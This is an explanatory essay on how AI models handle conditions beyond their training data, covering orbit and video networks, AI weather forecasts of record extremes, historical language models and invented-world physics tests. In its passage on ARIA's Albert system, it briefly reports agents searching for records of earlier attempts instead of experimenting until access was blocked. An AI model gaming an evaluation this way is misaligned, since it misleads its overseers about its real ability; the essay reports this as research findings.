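Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained several versions of the orbit network on stars with at most about a hundredth of the Sun's mass. They then gave each version 25 true forces per orbit for planets around a star as heavy as the Sun, and tested it on the remaining positions. The score was the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain version averaged 0.34. The best of nine versions, which used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how each body moves from one moment to the next, averaged 0.54, equivalent to an error of about 57 degrees.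 When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

Even this is a limited test of extrapolation, since the direction of the force does not depend on the star's mass. Christou and colleagues note that someone still has to test whether the force's predicted strength grows correctly with mass. The networks had been trained on systems with one planet, and they failed much more badly when the researchers tested four versions on systems with four planets, which also had different masses. All four predicted the planets' positions less accurately than a forecast in which the planets stood still.

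They also tried building some physics into a network that forecasts a pendulum's motion from two images. The network solves an equation whose general form the researchers supplied and whose details it learned in training. Over 20 seconds, its typical error in the angle was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for an ordinary network. But when gravity was one and a half times as strong, the advantage disappeared, with errors of 0.91 and 0.87 respectively. Every training example had the same gravity, so the network learned an equation with that strength fixed in it, and two images do not contain enough information to correct it.

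### Videos of moving balls

Under the law of inertia, a ball with no force on it keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video-generating networks could learn this from examples. They trained networks with 22 million to 310 million parameters on up to 3 million short simulated videos of balls that rolled steadily, collided or fell. Each network then received the first three frames of a new video, enough to show how fast the ball was moving, and generated the rest.

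For steady motion inside the training range, the largest of these networks had an average speed error of 0.012 in the simulator's units, barely above the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the videos. For balls whose speed or size lay outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range, which for a medium-sized network was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. An even larger network, with 456 million parameters, did no better outside the range.

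The researchers trained a network only on videos of fast balls, with speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, then gave it the opening frames of videos of slower ones. In the videos it generated, the balls sped up towards the speeds in the training data. When the training data also included mirror images, so that some balls moved from right to left, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. The network seemed to be copying the closest examples it had. In another test, all the training videos showed either red balls or blue squares. The network then turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 trials.

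The networks did much better when the training data included conditions on both sides of the new ones. When the researchers left out a wide band of middle speeds, balls in that band drifted towards the speeds of the faster or slower examples, but as the gap narrowed, the network predicted the missing speeds correctly. In collisions, too, speeds missing from the middle of the training range caused few problems, while those beyond its edges caused large errors. Planck had a similar advantage in October 1900, because he had measurements from both ends of the spectrum.

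More varied training data also helped models handle new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used eight kinds of object and showed four at a time, along with a red ball. When the training videos covered only six of the 70 possible combinations, human judges found 67 per cent of the model's videos of new combinations physically implausible, compared with 10 per cent when the training videos covered 60. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, objects in videos from current generators usually fall and liquids usually flow, but the models do not enforce any physical law.

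A network can also make predictions about a new system if it first receives some data from that system. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) describes a transformer that was trained on one dynamical system and then forecast another it had not been trained on. It used the new system's past behaviour to estimate how that system tends to move. This is useful in practice, but it requires measurements from the new conditions, which physicists lacked until they built better furnaces and found faster electrons.

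### Record-breaking weather

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Their training data usually begin in 1979, so a heatwave that breaks every local record since then may be unlike anything they were trained on. Physics-based forecasting models solve the equations of atmospheric motion, which still apply when conditions break records.

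Early tests of AI weather models on conditions outside their training data were discouraging. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested several models on versions of a 2017 California storm set in a warmer future and a cooler past. Compared with a physics-based simulation, two of the models lost nearly all of the effect of the future warming within 24 hours. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all strong tropical cyclones (Category 3 to 5) from the training data of the model FourCastNet. The retrained model forecast global weather about as well as before but could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, which suggests that it had learned from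 storms elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues then compared three AI models with the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to the summary in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the AI models underestimated how often records for heat, cold and wind were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a built-in difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

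Van Velthoven and colleagues think this conclusion goes too far. Each of the three AI models gave a single forecast instead of a range of possibilities. For a model trained to minimise squared error, the best single forecast is the average of everything that could happen. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature in some town follows a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, and that the record is 40 °C. The record then has a 9 per cent chance of falling. A perfect forecast of the average is 38 °C, which is at least 2 degrees too low whenever the record falls. The error looks even larger if only the largest record-breakers are examined.

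A fairer test is how much probability a model gives to a record. This can be measured for newer AI models because they produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. It used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the record fell, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24 per cent lower than ECMWF's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent lower. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the record-breaking temperatures were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

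Part of this advantage came from errors in ECMWF's forecasts that are easy to correct. A standard statistical adjustment reduced the share of records that ECMWF missed completely to between 9 and 16 per cent, as low as the AI models' share. But it reduced ECMWF's Brier score by only 14 per cent, so the AI models' forecasts were still better overall.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on weather further beyond the records. In two-day forecasts of heat, the AI models scored 18 to 34 per cent better than ECMWF at the record itself, and 55 to 62 per cent better at two standard deviations beyond it (measured by how much each place's monthly extreme varies from year to year). The second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because only 28 cases in the whole year were so extreme and much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's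 forecasts were 18 per cent worse than ECMWF's. The results for wind were also mixed. In ten-day forecasts at the same distance beyond the record, only one of the four models beat ECMWF.

Local records are also a poor guide to whether an event is outside a model's training range. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the largest amount in the training data for its region. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two AI models forecast this rainfall up to eight days ahead, and that researchers attributed the forecasts to learning from similar events in other regions, which they call translocation. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a model could learn about strong cyclones from those in another ocean.

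*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a success without such examples. The researchers built a rainfall generator called StormGen and removed from its training data the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the initial rainfall of each removed storm and instructed it to produce something extreme. Many of the generated storms were longer and more intense than any left in the training data. Generating such storms is easier than estimating how often they should occur, and 96 examples are too few to test such estimates well.

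Heat capacities offered an opportunity similar to translocation. Under Einstein's 1907 formula, diamond at room temperature has the same fraction of its classical heat capacity as lead at about 16 K. Weber's measurements on diamond therefore showed how every solid would behave in the cold, but nobody could recognise this until Einstein's theory supplied the ratio that connects the two cases.

The AI failures also differ from those of 1900 because the correct laws are already known. The air in a record heatwave obeys the same equations as the air on an ordinary summer's day, and forecasters have long had those equations. An AI model that fails beyond the record has learned too little of a known law. In the orbit and video experiments, too, the researchers wrote the correct law into their simulators and could look up the right answer. Wien's law and Newton's constant mass failed because the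 accepted laws were wrong, and a perfect copy of those laws would have failed in the same way.

### Agreement and confidence

At noon on 19 July 2022, London was hotter than at any time in the ERA5 record since 1979. Wessel and colleagues found that all 50 members of ECMWF's ensemble forecast were too low, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The same physics-based model had produced all 50, so their agreement did not show that they were reliable.

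A simple calculation shows how little a shared error shrinks when one adds more forecasts. Suppose that n models have errors of typical size σ, and that the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors are independent, so that ρ is 0, averaging ten models reduces the error to 0.32σ. If ρ is 0.8, the error of the average is still 0.91σ. The models then differ from one another by only about √(1 − ρ) × σ, or 0.45σ, so anyone who judges the average by their spread will think it twice as accurate as it is.

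Models trained on the same range of data can easily have correlated errors. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found an example in tropical cyclones when they compared ECMWF's ensemble with GenCast and FGN, two AI models that work differently but both started their training on ERA5. The AI models were better at predicting where a storm would go. FGN gave more probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF did for about 90 per cent of the 41 cyclones the researchers scored in 2025. But in the first days of the forecast, both AI models underestimated the strongest winds by similar amounts.

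ERA5 itself is known to underestimate cyclone winds. The developers had later trained both models on ECMWF's operational data, which has stronger winds, but this did not remove the error. Chalumeau and colleagues think the original training data still influence the models. Their comparison does not prove this, but it shows that two models with different designs can agree on a wrong wind speed.

The data used to judge the forecasts can share the same errors. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI weather models depend on physics-based models for their training data, their starting conditions and the data used to score them. Wessel and colleagues show that the choice of scoring data can change the results for extremes. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022, and ECMWF's operational data contain 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear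 in both. They also tested 2020 forecasts from a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5. It clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5, but was the worst of all the models when scored against the operational data.

For a more independent check, they compared the 2022 forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen still had Brier scores for record heat 7 to 19 per cent lower than ECMWF's. The stations are only partly independent, because both sets of reference data use their readings, but the AI models had not trained on them directly.

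One way to train models without knowing the right answers is to reward them for agreeing with one another. This can reduce errors that differ between models, but not errors they all share. Suppose several networks that learned Newton's formula for kinetic energy from slow particles are trained to agree about particles moving at 0.9c. They already agree, so the training changes nothing, and they all still predict less than a third of the true energy. The agreement between Planck's theory and Wien's in 1899 was just as uninformative, because Planck's derivation already contained Wien's law.

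Researchers can also check a model's forecast probabilities by counting how often the events happen. If the probabilities are reliable, events given a 30 per cent chance should happen about 30 per cent of the time. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen passed a related test on record-breaking heat. Three days ahead, heat records were broken between 0.94 and 0.97 times as often as these models forecast, but 1.48 times as often as ECMWF's ensemble predicted.

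Van Velthoven and colleagues found much larger errors for heat further beyond the record. Two days ahead, two of their AI models forecast heat two standard deviations beyond the record more than twice as often as it happened, and two forecast it only about two thirds as often. ECMWF's ensemble forecast it more than eight times as often as it happened. Part of the ensemble's error may come from scoring the forecasts against ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of ECMWF's model, and the 28 cases are too few to measure any of these ratios precisely. Still, the AI models' good performance at the edge of their training data did not guarantee reliable probabilities beyond it.

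Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement, especially if the models rest on different assumptions. Physicists could see from Abraham's and Lorentz's formulas alone that tests on faster electrons would distinguish the two theories more clearly, though the formulas did not show which theory was wrong.

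## AI systems asked to find the theory that comes next

The networks that learned from orbits, videos and weather all had data produced by known laws. Finding a law that appears nowhere in the training data is harder. Researchers have tested AI systems on this in two ways. Some train a language model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery. Others invent a world with its own laws and ask a model to work them out.

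### The 1911 test

In February 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, what would convince him that a machine had general intelligence. He suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the Indian Institute of Science's transcript *Fireside Chat* (2026), he says such systems are still a few years away. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him saying that today's systems "clearly would not be capable of doing that".

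General relativity suits this kind of test because every measurement Einstein needed was available by 1911. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian gravity predicts. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, notes that the physicist Loránd Eötvös had also shown, to about one part in a billion, that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration.

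Part of the theory was in print too. In the 1907 review article that discussed Kaufmann's electrons, Einstein proposed that physics in an accelerating laboratory is the same as physics in a gravitational field. By 1911 he had used this idea to predict that the Sun bends starlight, although his figure was half the correct one. A system trained on text up to 1911 would start with these results, but it would still have to discover that gravity is a curvature of space and time and find the equations that describe it.

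Examiners could check the answer against Mercury. In general relativity, a planet's orbit turns during each revolution by an extra angle of

6πGM ÷ [c²a(1 − e²)],

where G is the constant of gravitation, M the Sun's mass, a half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this is 0.1035 seconds of arc, which adds up to 43 over the planet's 415 revolutions per century. The formula has no adjustable constant.

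Matching this number would not be enough to pass, because a wrong theory can match it too. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall accounted for Mercury's motion by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. To distinguish such a theory from Einstein's, astronomers needed a different kind of observation, such as the 1919 measurements of starlight passing close to the Sun.

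Five researchers published a more detailed version of the test in May 2026. A committee chooses a past breakthrough without telling the system's developers which one, and collects the knowledge available before that breakthrough. The system works on the problems scientists faced at the time, with a team of experts as its research assistant. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible in that period, the team supplies the result, running the experiment if necessary. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

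The research assistants would matter a great deal if the committee chose Planck's discovery. Text published before 1900 does not include Rubens and Kurlbaum's far-infrared measurements, and nearly all the relevant text supports Wien's law. A system would have to doubt that law, even though it fitted most of the data, before asking for a measurement of how radiation at wavelengths of about 50 micrometres changes with temperature.

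### Models trained on old text

In April 2026 the independent researcher Michael Hla tried an experiment of this kind. He trained a historical language model, one that learns only from text published before a chosen year, in this case 1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). He then trained it further, with a modern language model judging its answers. Finally, he gave it findings and puzzles connected with the origins of quantum theory and relativity, including the ultraviolet catastrophe and the photoelectric effect (in which light knocks electrons out of a metal), and asked it to explain them.

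*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that the model mostly failed. One of its better answers was that light in the photoelectric effect breaks up into many separate pulses, but it did not develop the idea. More often it imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

The answer about pulses sounds like Einstein's light quanta of 1905, but it is weak evidence of a discovery. Newton had thought that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books often discuss his theory. Einstein added that each quantum of light has an energy hν. An electron can then leave the metal with an energy of at most

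hν − W,

where W is the energy it needs to escape. This means that the electrons' greatest energy depends on the colour of the light and not on its brightness, which experimenters could test. The bare statement that light comes in pulses does not lead to any such prediction.

Hla's prompts also contained substantial hints. Physicists noticed the ultraviolet catastrophe only after 1900, so a prompt about it reveals which calculation to do and that the result is a problem. Planck was also working on a different problem, the failure of Wien's law in the far infrared. For general relativity, Hla supplied the idea that started Einstein on the theory, his thought experiment about a lift in which a passenger cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

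The modern judge may have revealed more of the answer. A judge with knowledge of quantum theory can favour answers that resemble it, and over many rounds these preferences can steer a model towards ideas absent from its training text, just as calls of "warmer" and "colder" guide someone searching a room.

Other groups have trained larger historical models. Talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and compares it with Talkie and with Hla's model, which is called GPT-1900 in the paper. The table gives some of the results. The science questions come from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test for schoolchildren on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The last two columns show how many historical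 events each model described correctly under the more lenient of two scoring rules.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | School science questions | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 24% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 28% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 36% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 | 52% | | |

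GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the science questions, which Luo and colleagues gave to the models before training them to answer questions. Its failure to discover quantum theory is therefore very weak evidence of what a stronger model could do with the same text. A stronger model is hard to build because modern models are trained on trillions of tokens and the supply of old text is limited.

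The last column measures leakage, the later knowledge that slips into a historical model. Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues, which may date every volume of a journal to the year the journal began. The model had been trained on text about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 because a later volume of an old series had passed the filter. Such errors are a particular problem for tests in physics. *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, for example, began in 1827 and published an account of general relativity in 1916, which a catalogue could date to 1827.

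These leakage figures are low partly because the models can reproduce so little of their training text. TypewriterLM could describe only a fifth of the events from before its cut-off. If it can describe the same share of leaked events, a score of 0.6 per cent implies that about 3 per cent of the later events are in its training text. The events also come from Wikipedia's timelines, so the test barely covers ideas in physics. Talkie could name the American president of 1936, and 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

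To keep modern ideas out of the later training, Luo and colleagues taught TypewriterLM to answer questions using passages from its own period. Every word of an answer had to come from the source passage or from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Hla had instead used answers written freely by modern models. The stricter method did not make the answers much worse, since an AI judge preferred TypewriterLM's answers to GPT-1900's in 46.5 per cent of comparisons.

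TypewriterLM's training text is also entirely in English, and almost 98 per cent of it comes from books in Harvard's library. Wien, Planck, Lummer, Pringsheim and Einstein published mainly in German journals. A model trained on English books might fail the 1911 test simply because its training text lacked most of the physics that Einstein knew.

### Physics in invented worlds

An invented world avoids leakage because nobody has written down its laws. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave three language models short descriptions of what an observer would see in such a world. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which have since had successors. Each had to find a small set of rules that explained the observations, restate the rules precisely, use them to predict new cases, and check its own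 work for mistakes.

In the first world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces Newton's F = ma. A block reaches full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster than light ones and different laws apply in the heavens and on Earth. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 per cent per second, including the swing of a spring, the heat of a cup and the spin of a top.

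The models were not allowed to use familiar terms such as "inertia", "friction" or "energy", even to say that these did not apply. Each model tried each world five times. A Claude model and a GPT model marked all the answers, including those from their own model families, and if they disagreed too often, a person settled the disagreements. A trial failed if the rules or predictions contained a single mistake.

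| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The totals understate how well the models did in the first world. GPT-5.5 found the correct rules and made correct predictions in all five trials, but failed three of them because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Judged on physics alone, the models passed 9 of the 15 trials. Gemini made a more serious mistake in four of its five trials, where it interpreted the observations as following F = ma even though they contradict it.

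One of the failures in Aristotle's world shows how a marking scheme can demand more than the evidence supports. Claude predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air. Zhang marked this as wrong because Aristotle held that a vacuum is impossible, so the correct answer was to reject the question. But the observations described everyday life, where nobody sees a vacuum. To be marked correct, Claude had to extrapolate beyond those observations in the same way as Aristotle.

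In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. All 60 had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong size. The usual mistake was to assume that an unseen energy was decaying and to calculate everything else from it. For a spring that swings 10 centimetres at first, the rule of the world gives

10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.7 centimetres

after 100 seconds. The energy of an ordinary spring is proportional to the square of its swing. If the energy shrank by 1 per cent per second, the swing would therefore shrink by only about half a per cent, and after 100 seconds it would still be 6 centimetres. One of the observations gave the figure of 3.7 centimetres for just such a spring, so the models had the evidence against this assumption in front of them.

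The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the physics, the model reviewed its work and reported no errors. These results suggest that the models could often find an unfamiliar law but tended to fall back on the familiar one in their calculations.

Zhang's models had to work with the observations they received, but Albert, a system built by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), does its own experiments, though only in simulation. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five invented worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules and between three and six simulated instruments. One part of Albert proposes several hypotheses and experiments to test them, a second chooses among them, and a third carries out the chosen experiment.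 The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours pass.

The results depended heavily on the world. In chemistry, Albert found all five rules with GPT-5.5 as its language model but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world of cause and effect, it found every rule with Gemini and all but one with GPT-5.5. In physics, ecology and genetics, it found no more than three of the five with either model, and no model that ARIA tested found all five. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

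ARIA's scoring was generous, counting only the best of each model's three attempts per world. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule on each attempt would get full marks about 70 per cent of the time. Albert also lost no marks for submitting false rules alongside true ones, even though a set of laws explains little if half of them are false. In early runs the agents sometimes looked for the records of previous attempts instead of experimenting, until ARIA blocked access to them.

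Physicists in 1900 had laws that worked very well over the whole range they had measured, and nothing in those laws showed where they might fail. Zhang's worlds do not reproduce this situation. The laws F = mv and 1 per cent decay hold under all conditions, and in Aristotle's world the models received descriptions of both the Earth and the heavens. A closer test would give a system instruments with a limited range, let it find a simple law that fits, and then see whether it requests better instruments. ARIA keeps its laws secret so that they stay out of training data, and outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of them works like this.

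### The dispute about the leap

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot make discoveries like Einstein's. Following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case to predict a result. Induction finds a general rule from many cases and their results. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few data to find general relativity by induction and could not have deduced its axioms, because axioms are where deduction starts, so he must have used abduction.

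Zahavy accepts that a modern model might manage the deductions if it were given Einstein's assumptions, but he calls language models "structurally incapable" of the leap to those assumptions. Einstein made that leap by imagining physical experiences, such as falling freely, and a language model has only text. Zahavy thinks a system would need a realistic internal simulation of the physical world to do the same.

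The last step of this argument is the weakest. It shows how one physicist reached one theory, but not that his was the only way to reach it. Zahavy's account of general relativity also has to treat the leap as a single event, although Einstein took eight years to get from his first idea about acceleration to the final equations.

In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda use Planck's case to argue that language models lack this ability. They rely on the mistaken story that Planck introduced the quantum to escape the ultraviolet catastrophe. 张 also gets the history wrong, saying that Planck noticed his formula did not quite fit the data and refused to dismiss the difference as experimental error. That describes Lummer and Pringsheim better than Planck, who still defended Wien's law in March 1900.

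The actual history looks much less like a single leap. Planck found his formula by joining two expressions that each worked at one end of the spectrum, which is close to what Zahavy calls induction. His search for an assumption to explain the formula does count as abduction, but he borrowed the method of counting from Boltzmann, and other physicists took another decade to work out what the quantum meant. If a series of modest steps led to a theory this new, an AI system that is good at such steps might also reach such a theory, provided it had the measurements.

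That may be possible, but in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) find no case in which a present system has done it. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories. The first is new solutions and predictions, such as AI weather forecasts. The second is new equations, and AI has contributed a few, including a candidate formula for the concentration of dark matter. The third is new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity, and they list no AI discoveries in this category.

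Shalyt and colleagues disagree with Zahavy about the reason and do not think AI lacks creativity. In 2026 an OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics to disprove Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some new small-scale abstractions and did not just search by brute force. He added that the model still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

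Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI systems lack the skill to judge which of many new ideas deserves years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from. Developers also train models to give answers that people find reasonable, which favours the majority opinion in a field and could be a problem when the majority is wrong. In 1913, Planck and Nernst were still excusing Einstein's light quanta as a mistake, and a model trained to agree with the leading physicists of that year would have learned to reject them.

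This explanation fits the history better than Zahavy's but is hard to test, because people rarely make discoveries in the third category either. Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that the obstacle is physics itself, and that the remaining theories are too complicated or impossible to check by experiment. They suggest that if AI systems can find simple theories in invented worlds and rediscover old ones from historical text, but still find nothing new in the real world, the AI may not be the obstacle.

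### Proofs and measurements

AI systems have become very good at problems within established physics. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers from Yale and elsewhere examined 250 AI answers marked wrong on six physics tests. Only 12 contained real physics mistakes. Most of the others were marked wrong because of faults in the questions or the grading, and after corrections some models scored as high as 94 per cent.

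In mathematics, AI has solved problems that people had not. Besides disproving the unit distance conjecture, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how many fewer times a quantum computer has to read its input than a classical one does. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, verified the proof.

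These successes do not show that AI can find the next physical theory, because anyone who accepts a proof's axioms and checks each step can be sure of the conclusion without measuring anything under new conditions. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Lean can establish that a result follows from its axioms, but was not designed to discover that the axioms need replacing. Newton's mechanics would pass any such check. Lorentz's 1908 proof that classical physics leads to the Rayleigh-Jeans law would also pass, because it was valid, but the law gives a false description of the light from a silver plate.

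Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) also makes the general point that theories in physics need experimental confirmation, however well AI solves the problems. How long confirmation takes depends on the apparatus. Rubens confirmed Planck's formula overnight because he had already made the measurements, but no deflection experiment confirmed Lorentz's 1904 formula for the mass of a fast electron to within 1 per cent until 1940. A faster theorist would not have shortened that wait, but an AI system might have, by designing a better experiment.
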